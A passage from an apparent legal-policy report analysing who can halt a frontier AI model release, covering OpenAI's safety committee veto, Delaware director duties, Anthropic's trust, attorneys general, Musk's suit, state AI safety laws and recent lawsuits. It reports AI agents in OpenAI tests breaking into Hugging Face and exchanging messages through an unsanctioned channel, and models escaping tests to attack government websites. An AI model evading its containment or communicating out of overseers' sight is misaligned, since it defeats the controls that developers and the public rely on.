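The nonprofit is a stockholder because it holds all of the PBC's Class N stock, and a stockholder's contract may require the consent of a body such as the SSC. Based on what is publicly known, section 122(18) very probably makes the SSC's approval right valid. Even if the section didn't apply, the right would be voidable at most, because the PBC could have put the same veto in its charter. If the parties signed the contract when the restructuring closed in October 2025, an opponent would have until roughly October 2028 to challenge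 it, although a court might allow more time because stockholders can't read the contract.

Enforcement is the bigger worry. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and here the parties are the PBC and the nonprofit. If the PBC released a model without approval, the nonprofit could ask the Court of Chancery to order the model's withdrawal, and it would have a good argument that money could not repair the harm. But the nonprofit's board would have to decide to sue a company whose board has almost the same members, and it could forgive the breach instead. Whether the SSC could hire lawyers and sue on its own may depend on the September 2024 document that sets out its powers. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that this document is not public.

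The PBC's charter also contains the clause that makes directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes this clause as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter alter the board's ordinary role. But section 365(a), which applies only to PBCs, requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. Where the PBC rules differ from the general ones, the PBC rules prevail.

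An investor who lost money when the SSC halted a model might therefore argue that the directors had to weigh that loss and that no charter could excuse them from doing so. If a court agreed, the clause would be void, and the three-year limit would not protect it. OpenAI could reply that the charter had already balanced the competing interests for one kind of decision, and that investors bought their shares on those terms. OpenAI's reading seems better, and a Delaware judge would review the balance very lightly anyway, but no court has ruled on the question.

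### What a stockholder can sue over

Executives make most release decisions, perhaps with the board's approval, and no one vetoes them. If a stockholder thinks a decision was reckless, the claim usually belongs to the corporation, so the stockholder has to sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the corporation. The stockholder must also either ask the board to sue or persuade the court that at least half of the directors could not consider such a request impartially.

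The main obstacle is the business judgment rule. Courts presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. If directors read the test results, asked questions and approved the release, a court won't overturn their decision even if the model later helps someone shut down a hospital. The stockholder has to show a conflict of interest, bad faith, gross negligence in gathering information, or a decision that no rational person could defend. Even when a stockholder proves gross negligence, directors rarely pay damages, because most Delaware charters shield them from liability for carelessness. Charters can't shield them from damages for disloyalty or bad faith.

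The rule protects decisions, so it gives little protection to directors who never made one. Under *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision, directors are disloyal if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central legal and safety risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Since 2023 the Court of Chancery has recognised a similar oversight duty for officers, which matters at AI companies because executives make most release decisions.

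Claims under *Caremark* almost always failed until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Two years later the Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the two crashes of the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

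Like Blue Bell, a frontier AI developer depends on a narrow range of products, and a single disaster could ruin it. But food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware judges are much less willing to apply *Caremark* to ordinary business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because bad bets are a normal part of banking. A developer's directors would argue that model misuse is also a business risk. That defence gets weaker as states pass AI safety laws, because directors could then be warned that a release would be illegal, not just risky.

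OpenAI and Anthropic both have board-level safety committees, so a claim that their boards set up no system at all would probably fail. A claim that they ignored warnings is more plausible. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a stockholder would want to know what OpenAI's directors had heard beforehand and what they did about it. Delaware law lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and similar records before suing. If the minutes showed several clear warnings and no response, the stockholder would have a serious case. If the warnings never reached the board, the directors might avoid liability, but the executives who withheld them might still be liable.

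Directors also may not break the law because doing so is profitable. The best-known statement of this rule comes from a 2011 Chancery decision about Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine had exploded the year before, killing 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that Massey's leaders had knowingly put production ahead of mine-safety law. The judge thought this a viable claim of disloyalty, since a Delaware corporation may pursue profit only by lawful means, but still refused to block the merger the stockholders were challenging. A board that knowingly violated a state statute by releasing a model, because it expected the revenue to exceed the fine, would be in the same position as Massey's directors. It couldn't rely on the business judgment rule, even if it had considered the decision carefully.

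PBC status gives stockholders an additional claim, but it is probably weak. A stockholder can allege that the directors failed to balance the three interests in section 365(a). Under section 365(b), however, directors satisfy their duties if their decision was informed and disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Members of the public can't bring the claim, even though the company exists partly for their benefit. Section 367 also requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

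### A stockholder with 1% sues

Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer with five directors, is a Delaware PBC listed on Nasdaq and worth $10 billion. The two directors on its safety committee ask for four more weeks of testing because a new model sometimes produces working instructions for attacking water-treatment plants. The full board reads the committee's memo, questions the engineers for two hours and votes three to two to release the model immediately, mainly because a rival is about to launch. The next day, a stockholder with 1% of the shares sues.

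If Alder's charter required the committee's consent to release any model, the stockholder would have a strong case, because the board would have exceeded its authority. But Alder's committee only gives advice, which a board is free to reject. A claim that the directors were careless also fails, since they informed themselves and had no personal stake in the outcome.

The stockholder may bring the balancing claim because 1% of Alder is worth $100 million, far above the $2 million minimum. If Alder were a private company, stockholders with another 1% would have to join the claim. The claim is weak on the merits in either case. The stockholder has to show that no sensible person could have voted for the release, and the two directors' dissents show only that a sensible person could have voted against it. A *Caremark* claim is no stronger, because the warning reached the board and the board discussed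 it.

If a state statute required the four weeks of testing, and the minutes recorded a director's remark that the fine would cost less than the delay, the stockholder would have a claim like the one in *Massey*. Neither the business judgment rule nor the charter's protection against damages would protect the three directors who voted for the release. The 2% minimum wouldn't apply, because the claim would be that the directors knowingly broke the law, not that they improperly balanced competing interests. A stockholder with a single share could therefore sue, subject to the usual rules for derivative suits.

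Even this claim would be unlikely to stop the release in time. The stockholder first needs the minutes, and Alder has five business days to answer a request for them before the stockholder can ask a court to order their disclosure. By then customers have had the model for a week. A judge could order Alder to withdraw it if the stockholder showed that the claim was likely to succeed and that waiting for a full trial would cause irreparable harm. That order would help if Alder ran the model on its own servers, but if Alder had published the weights, other people would have copies that no order against Alder could retrieve.

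### Enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement

A stockholder who thinks Anthropic's trustees are failing in their job has a different problem, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust lacks the beneficiaries who can sue trustees of most trusts for neglecting their interests. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it serves a purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. Delaware permits such trusts and lets the trust agreement name the people who may enforce them.

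Under the agreement Anthropic filed for its IPO, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of the "Non-Trust Voting Shares" to sue. It must have held that much continuously for at least a year and must keep it until the litigation ends. According to Sharma, the calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and shares the trustees own.

Leaving out the Class F share makes the threshold easier to meet. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so if it counted, shareholders would need about 20% of the remaining votes to reach 10% of the total. Still, most investors could not come close to holding 10% of a company as large as Anthropic. The strategic partners' Class N shares presumably don't count, since they generally carry no votes. Someone who first bought shares when trading began could not qualify for a year. A group that did qualify could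 lose its case partway through if one member sold their shares.

The voting trustees, the company and the holder of the Class F share can each enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold. The trust is supposed to check the company and the founders, so they have little reason to sue trustees for being too passive, though they might sue them for being too active. The trustees have a better reason to sue the company. Morley and his co-authors describe a broad contractual right to information and resources, with exceptions for things like confidential customer data, and trustees who wanted a model's test results could try to enforce that right.

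A successful suit probably wouldn't stop a release directly. A court might order trustees to fill an empty board seat or to stop acting outside the trust's purpose, but it would hesitate to tell them whom to elect. Sharma also points out that the 10% threshold applies only to enforcing the trust. A stockholder with a *Caremark* claim against Anthropic's directors doesn't have to meet it.

### What attorneys general can do about OpenAI

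The law treats charities differently from companies because the people a charity serves are usually too numerous or scattered to protect themselves. A state attorney general acts for them. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, including OpenAI's, whose beneficiaries the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those from elsewhere.

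California's memorandum with OpenAI adds specific rights to this general authority. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review these transactions at OpenAI's expense. The attorney general's staff is entitled to meet members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year and senior people from the PBC every quarter, or more often if needed. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

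Neither attorney general has a right to advance notice of a model release, which isn't on the 21-day list, and OpenAI could test and launch a model between two quarterly meetings. California can ask about a model at those meetings, but the clause requiring OpenAI to pay for experts doesn't cover a review of the model's test results. Changes to the SSC's authority aren't on the list either. OpenAI must give advance notice of them, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days.

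The attorneys general could still sue. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the SSC, for commercial reasons, failed to halt a dangerous release, because its members would then have broken their duty to the nonprofit's mission. That seems right in principle, but the attorney general would have to prove the commercial motive, and a court would probably give the committee much of the deference it gives to business directors. It would be far easier to prove that OpenAI had missed a deadline or failed to publish a required report. If time were short, an attorney general might achieve the most by calling the nonprofit's directors to remind them of their duties, since the directors can halt the release without a court order.

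Anthropic faces no equivalent supervision. It is not a charity, and Delaware's statute on purpose trusts covers trusts for noncharitable purposes, so the attorneys general probably have no special role in overseeing its trustees.

### Musk's suit and the limits of standing

Elon Musk tried as a private citizen to enforce a charity's obligations in court, as attorneys general do. He helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. Microsoft later became a defendant too. The complaint grew to 26 claims, but only two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, remained after Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, according to Fortune (2026).

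OpenAI argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. She cited a 1964 decision in which California's supreme court held that people with a special interest in a charitable trust, and not only the attorney general, may sue to enforce it. She also cited a 2005 decision in which a California appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship it had endowed at UCLA. She also relied on the current *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law, which lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who can enforce it. She found it irrelevant that Musk had given much of his money through intermediaries.

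But the judge had earlier dismissed Musk's derivative claims, in which he sought to recover on behalf of the OpenAI nonprofit. This became important three weeks before the trial, when Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any claim to money for himself. He instead asked the court to return assets to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the restructuring. He also asked the court to keep jurisdiction over "any future product release" touching OpenAI's founding commitments, with the power to punish contempt.

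That last request would have given a federal judge an ongoing role in OpenAI's deployment decisions. OpenAI (2026) replied that a court could not sensibly supervise a company's future business decisions without limit, and that the attorneys general already had the job of supervising the nonprofit. It also argued that Musk had no right to seek Altman's removal as a director. Under the California provision it cited, only a director, enough of the nonprofit's members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director.

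The judge never had to choose between these positions. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. For Musk's claims to be timely, the harms he alleged had to have occurred after a cutoff date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

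Musk's partial success on standing would help few people who want to stop a release. One federal trial judge's reading of California law doesn't bind other courts, and it covers donors who attached terms to their gifts. Musk said his terms were that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and keep its technology open source. A donor who wanted to block a dangerous model would need to have attached a safety condition to the gift. If a court had enforced Musk's open-source condition, it might even have pushed OpenAI to release more than it wanted to.

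Musk said he would appeal. A party normally can't appeal until the trial court has finished the whole case, and his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, so on May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. In July the trial judge appointed a retired judge to mediate the entire dispute. As of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language account published after August, the trial judge had not granted Musk's request and he had not filed a notice of appeal.

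What the trial put on the public record may matter more than its outcome. Peter Molk, a law professor at the University of Florida, told Metz and Rocha in *OpenAI celebrates court win against Musk, but more challenges lie ahead* that the case could give the attorneys general a reason to revisit OpenAI's structure. They would not need to have donated to OpenAI to do so. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that the information OpenAI provided was accurate and complete, and the state reserved all its other rights.

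## What state law can require, punish or stop

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require them to hire auditors. None of the three laws lets an official forbid a release. To stop a release, a state official has to persuade a judge, usually by relying on older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

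### Three laws built on the same text

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act reuse much of California's wording. All three cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

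| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Public report on each new model | At or before release | At or before release | At or before release |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
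| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
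| Can an official forbid a release? | No | No | No |

A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could skip these duties without risking a fine under those clauses.

A large developer's framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it reviews the evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, so officials should learn something about models that customers never see.

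SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Most of the events that count as a "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or a realised catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 probably meets none of those conditions. It might still qualify because the definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and the developer wasn't running a test designed to provoke deception. According to Not For Private Gain, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a channel they weren't supposed to have. A state could call that deception, but OpenAI could answer that an agent which finds a gap in its restrictions hasn't deceived anyone. It is quite possible that SB 53 didn't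 require a report on the break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot".

Illinois's audit requirement goes further than anything in the other two laws. A large developer must give an outside auditor access to unredacted material, may not have a financial interest in the auditor, and may not make the fee depend on the findings. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. But the auditor checks only whether the developer did what the act and its own framework require. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that this means compliance with the company's own standards. A developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The audit is also annual, so it may come months after a release that should have raised concern.

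A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the agency's costs. This rule resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Neither law gives the agency grounds to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. New York's new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, may write rules and consider further reporting requirements, but these powers do not extend to refusing a release.

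The injunction clause in California's SB 53 protects employees. A safety worker who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can ask a court for an order against the company, and the company can't suspend that order by appealing. SB 53 has no similar clause for stopping the danger the employee reported. Newsom has since signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, but a research programme doesn't give anyone the authority to use one.

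These laws matter outside the three states because a developer is unlikely to keep separate safety procedures for states without them. Lawmakers say the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national compliance standard.

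### The ban New York repealed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer whose tests showed such a risk would have had to fix the model or hold it back, rather than just publish the results.

Even so, developers would not have needed an official's approval before releasing a model. The developer would have judged the risk first, and an attorney general who disagreed would have had to convince a court. That would have been difficult, since experts don't agree on how to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, or how much risk is reasonable.

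Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. According to Davis Polk, the amendments were a condition of her approval and were meant to bring the act closer to California's. The replacement, which she signed on March 27, 2026, repealed the entire original text and contains no ban on risky deployment. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*: a first violation now costs at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat violation $3 million instead of $30 million. It omits the third-party audits that earlier drafts had included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

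The original act was to take effect 90 days after it became law, which would have been March 19, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. The ban may therefore have been in force for about a week, though nobody seems to have tried to use it.

When New York dropped the ban, it gave up the clearest statutory text that a judge could have relied on to block a particular release. It also gave up the chance for courts to start making the standard for AI more definite by deciding cases, as they have done with the standards of reasonable care for carmakers and hospitals. There is still a respectable argument for dropping the ban, because a company can't easily tell in advance what a court will find unreasonable and might hold back useful models out of caution.

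### How a disclosure law hardens a promise

All three laws require a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and "comply with" it. The state doesn't dictate how cautious the framework should be, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks a promise it made in it.

Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer, has revenue of $600 million. Its framework promises that two outside laboratories will check its safeguards before it releases any model with dangerous biological skills. No law required Alder to promise this. If Alder launches such a model after only one laboratory has finished, California can sue for up to $1 million. The attorney general has to prove only that Alder broke its promise, not that the model is dangerous or that anyone has been hurt. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for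 breaking the framework. Good faith could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

A million dollars is less than 0.2% of Alder's annual revenue, so the fine alone might not change its decision. But one release could involve several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the state laws don't clearly limit how much a company can owe for a single day.

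The indirect consequences are probably more serious. Before SB 53, Alder's directors could waive a voluntary safety policy if they thought it wise. Now, if they knowingly approve a release that breaks the framework, they are approving a violation of a statute and risk a claim of disloyalty like the one against Massey Energy's leaders.

A breach might even justify an injunction. California's unfair competition law treats a violation of almost any other law as an unlawful business practice, which a court may forbid, and SB 53 leaves remedies under existing law intact. The attorney general could therefore ask a judge to block a release that would violate the developer's framework. This theory is untested, and oddly, the judge would be enforcing a standard that the developer itself wrote.

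That is also the main weakness of the arrangement, because a company that faces penalties for breaking specific promises has a reason to make vague ones. It can also change its promises, since SB 53 requires it only to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Alder could drop the second laboratory on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and announce the change three weeks later. The attorney general might argue that the old framework, still on Alder's website, misled the public in the meantime. But if Alder also published the change on Monday, it would have broken no promise.

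### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's documents show how a company can respond to these incentives. Its Preparedness Framework predates SB 53. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one.

Critics point to four differences between the Preparedness Framework and OpenAI's newer framework. Only the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further if it reaches "critical" capability in biology, cyber operations or AI research. It also has OpenAI work with third parties on evaluations, whereas under the newer framework OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". Only the older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging capabilities and safeguards. The older document also applies to models that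 OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one deals largely with external deployment.

If OpenAI skipped an outside evaluation that the Preparedness Framework calls for, it could still say it had kept every promise in the document it wrote for California. The critics infer that OpenAI is less committed to whatever it left out of that document. A more innocent explanation is that any lawyer would advise a client to promise a regulator the legal minimum and do more voluntarily. Both could be true, and either way the law encouraged OpenAI to keep its stronger commitments in the Preparedness Framework, which is harder to enforce.

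The older document still matters legally, because SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it followed the Preparedness Framework when it didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty for the statement. He could also argue that the newer framework is incomplete, because the law requires a framework to cover internal use. OpenAI would probably answer that the law requires only a description of its approach and that the newer framework contains one.

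An earlier dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as "high", and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it said this one had not been shown to do. It acknowledged that the framework was ambiguous on this point but said it had complied with the law.

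The attorney general hasn't announced any action on the accusation, and no court has ruled on how to read an ambiguous framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state. But they tend to give laws that impose penalties a narrow reading, which would favour OpenAI. If the company's reading prevails whenever it is plausible, the state will have little left to enforce.

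### Unfair practices, nuisance and defective products

State officials have so far relied much more on general law. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in as an enforcer of consumer law, not as a supervisor of charities. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The claims are for public nuisance and for violating the ban on unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

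A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably endangers the health or property of a whole community. States have brought nuisance claims against factories for centuries and more recently over products, with mixed results. A California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint in 2017, but Oklahoma's supreme court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021. Manufacturers usually object that they no longer controlled the product when it did harm. OpenAI can't easily make that objection about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during OpenAI's own tests.

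Bonta's suit also shows that general law can apply to a decision to test a model, whereas SB 53 requires public reports only when a developer deploys one.

Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, combines unfair-practices and nuisance claims with product liability. In September, the state requested an injunction that would require OpenAI to get a third party's approval before developing any model and would keep ChatGPT from minors in Florida, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). If a judge granted the full request, the third party could block OpenAI from developing new models, a power that no legislature has created.

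The order might not reach beyond Florida, though. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the provision Florida relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". OpenAI trains its models elsewhere, so a Florida judge can more easily restrict what it sells to Floridians than what its engineers do in San Francisco. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry, not for one company.

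Eight more states, including Iowa, Arizona and West Virginia, each sued OpenAI in their own courts on October 14. Their complaints mostly concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially teenagers. But the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). A judge would probably struggle to decide whether OpenAI had met that condition. The requests about how ChatGPT treats children look much easier to grant, and OpenAI says it has already introduced age-specific protections.

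Product liability mainly compensates people after they are hurt. In California, a manufacturer is liable for a design whose risks outweigh its benefits, and a jury may consider whether a safer design was feasible. It used to be doubtful that a chatbot counted as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Families have since brought similar cases against OpenAI. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) mentions one over a teenager's fatal overdose.

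The disclosure laws could make such cases easier to win, because a developer that publishes a summary of a model's risks tells future plaintiffs what it knew at release. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have shielded developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. The act that Illinois passed in July instead leaves existing remedies unchanged.

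Laws not specific to AI can also discourage developers from delaying a model. In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division under antitrust law. They allege that the companies made an illegal pact on September 12, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public statements of agreement are weak evidence of a conspiracy, but antitrust law treats a company that delays its own model quite differently from four rivals that agree to delay theirs together. Amodei had already suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety talks.

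### The suit to halt new models

Private groups made the broadest attempt to stop releases. On November 12, 2026, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They claim the companies are violating California's unfair competition law by creating a public nuisance that endangers health and interferes with the use of property such as computer systems.

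Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Amodei and Elon Musk on the possible destruction of civilisation, and it describes models that escaped from tests and attacked government websites, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The nonprofits also argue that the danger will grow as companies let their models develop the next generation with less human involvement, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

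The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models long enough for safety measures to catch up. Existing products would stay available. On November 13, the day after the filing, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that nothing had changed yet for users. No ruling has been reported since.

The groups must first show they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. That may be enough. In 2023 California's supreme court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time responding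 to one of Aetna's policies. The time must serve a mission the group already had, and time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

A California judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win and whether the plaintiff would suffer more without the order than the defendant would under it. A very strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

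The executives' warnings of harm are dramatic but not specific enough. Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes very badly doesn't show what Google's next model will do before a trial in 2028. The break-ins are better evidence because they have already happened, but they support an order about careless testing more than a freeze on every new model from five companies. A freeze would also keep older models in service when some of their replacements are safer.

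A private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction in California normally must post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. No nonprofit could cover several months of lost business at five of the largest AI developers, although a judge has some discretion over the amount.

Bonta is in a much better position. A public official doesn't have to show lost money or post a bond. California courts also presume that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant if the official will probably win and is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions, a rule the state's supreme court set in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm, and an AI developer probably could. Still, if a California court ever halts a release, the attorney general is more likely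 than Public Citizen to be the plaintiff.

The companies have several plausible defences, and will probably argue that a court shouldn't set policy for an entire industry. California judges do sometimes decline unfair-competition claims that would require them to settle complicated economic questions. OpenAI made a similar argument when a Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep ChatGPT out of the state until the company proved it safe. It replied that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's essay in Today Headline, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. That defence is strong against a general freeze but weak against a narrower order, such as one on whether a company may run hacking tests without live monitoring.

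The defendants may also argue that a judge who imposed a ban would be overruling California's legislature, which considered the dangers of frontier models and chose to require disclosure in SB 53. This argument has some legal basis, because conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted can't be unfair competition. But SB 53 doesn't say that a developer may release any model it has described honestly, and its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so this seems to be the weakest of the defences.

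A free-speech defence is harder to assess. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some settings, and an order against publishing a model would look like a prior restraint, which courts rarely allow. An order about how a company isolates its agents during tests would be much less of a problem. The groups would have a better chance on nearly every point if they sought narrower orders.

### Whether a judge can act in time

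A developer can release a model in minutes. If the evidence is clear and the danger immediate, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two. But AI cases rarely meet those conditions, because the two sides disagree about what the model can do and the company holds much of the evidence.

Florida's motion, filed on September 28, was still pending in mid-November. Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena before he sued, almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring was no faster. A federal judge denied him an injunction in March 2025 and offered a trial later that year, but the trial was later moved to 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk in legal dispute over ChatGPT maker's business ambitions* (2025). OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, before the trial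 opened in April 2026.

Winning an injunction may not be enough to stop a company either. In May 2020 California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft under the unfair competition law for treating their drivers as contractors. They won a preliminary injunction in August, which is quick for such a large case. An appeals court suspended the order during the companies' appeal, then upheld it in October. In November voters approved a measure that changed the law, and the order never took effect. AI developers can release and replace several generations of models in that time.

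The new state laws give officials little advance warning. A developer has to publish its report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deployment, so the attorney general may learn about a dangerous test result only when customers do. Even a two-week gap between the report and the release would give a state time to read the report, hire an expert and ask for a restraining order. Without that gap, a court order usually has to undo a release that has already happened.

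An order issued after release can still take a model offline if it runs on the developer's own servers, but it can't recall published weights. An order to stop an open model must therefore come before publication to work, and none of the three state laws guarantees that officials will have any warning by then.

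## Federal disclosure and testing rules, and proposed powers to halt a model

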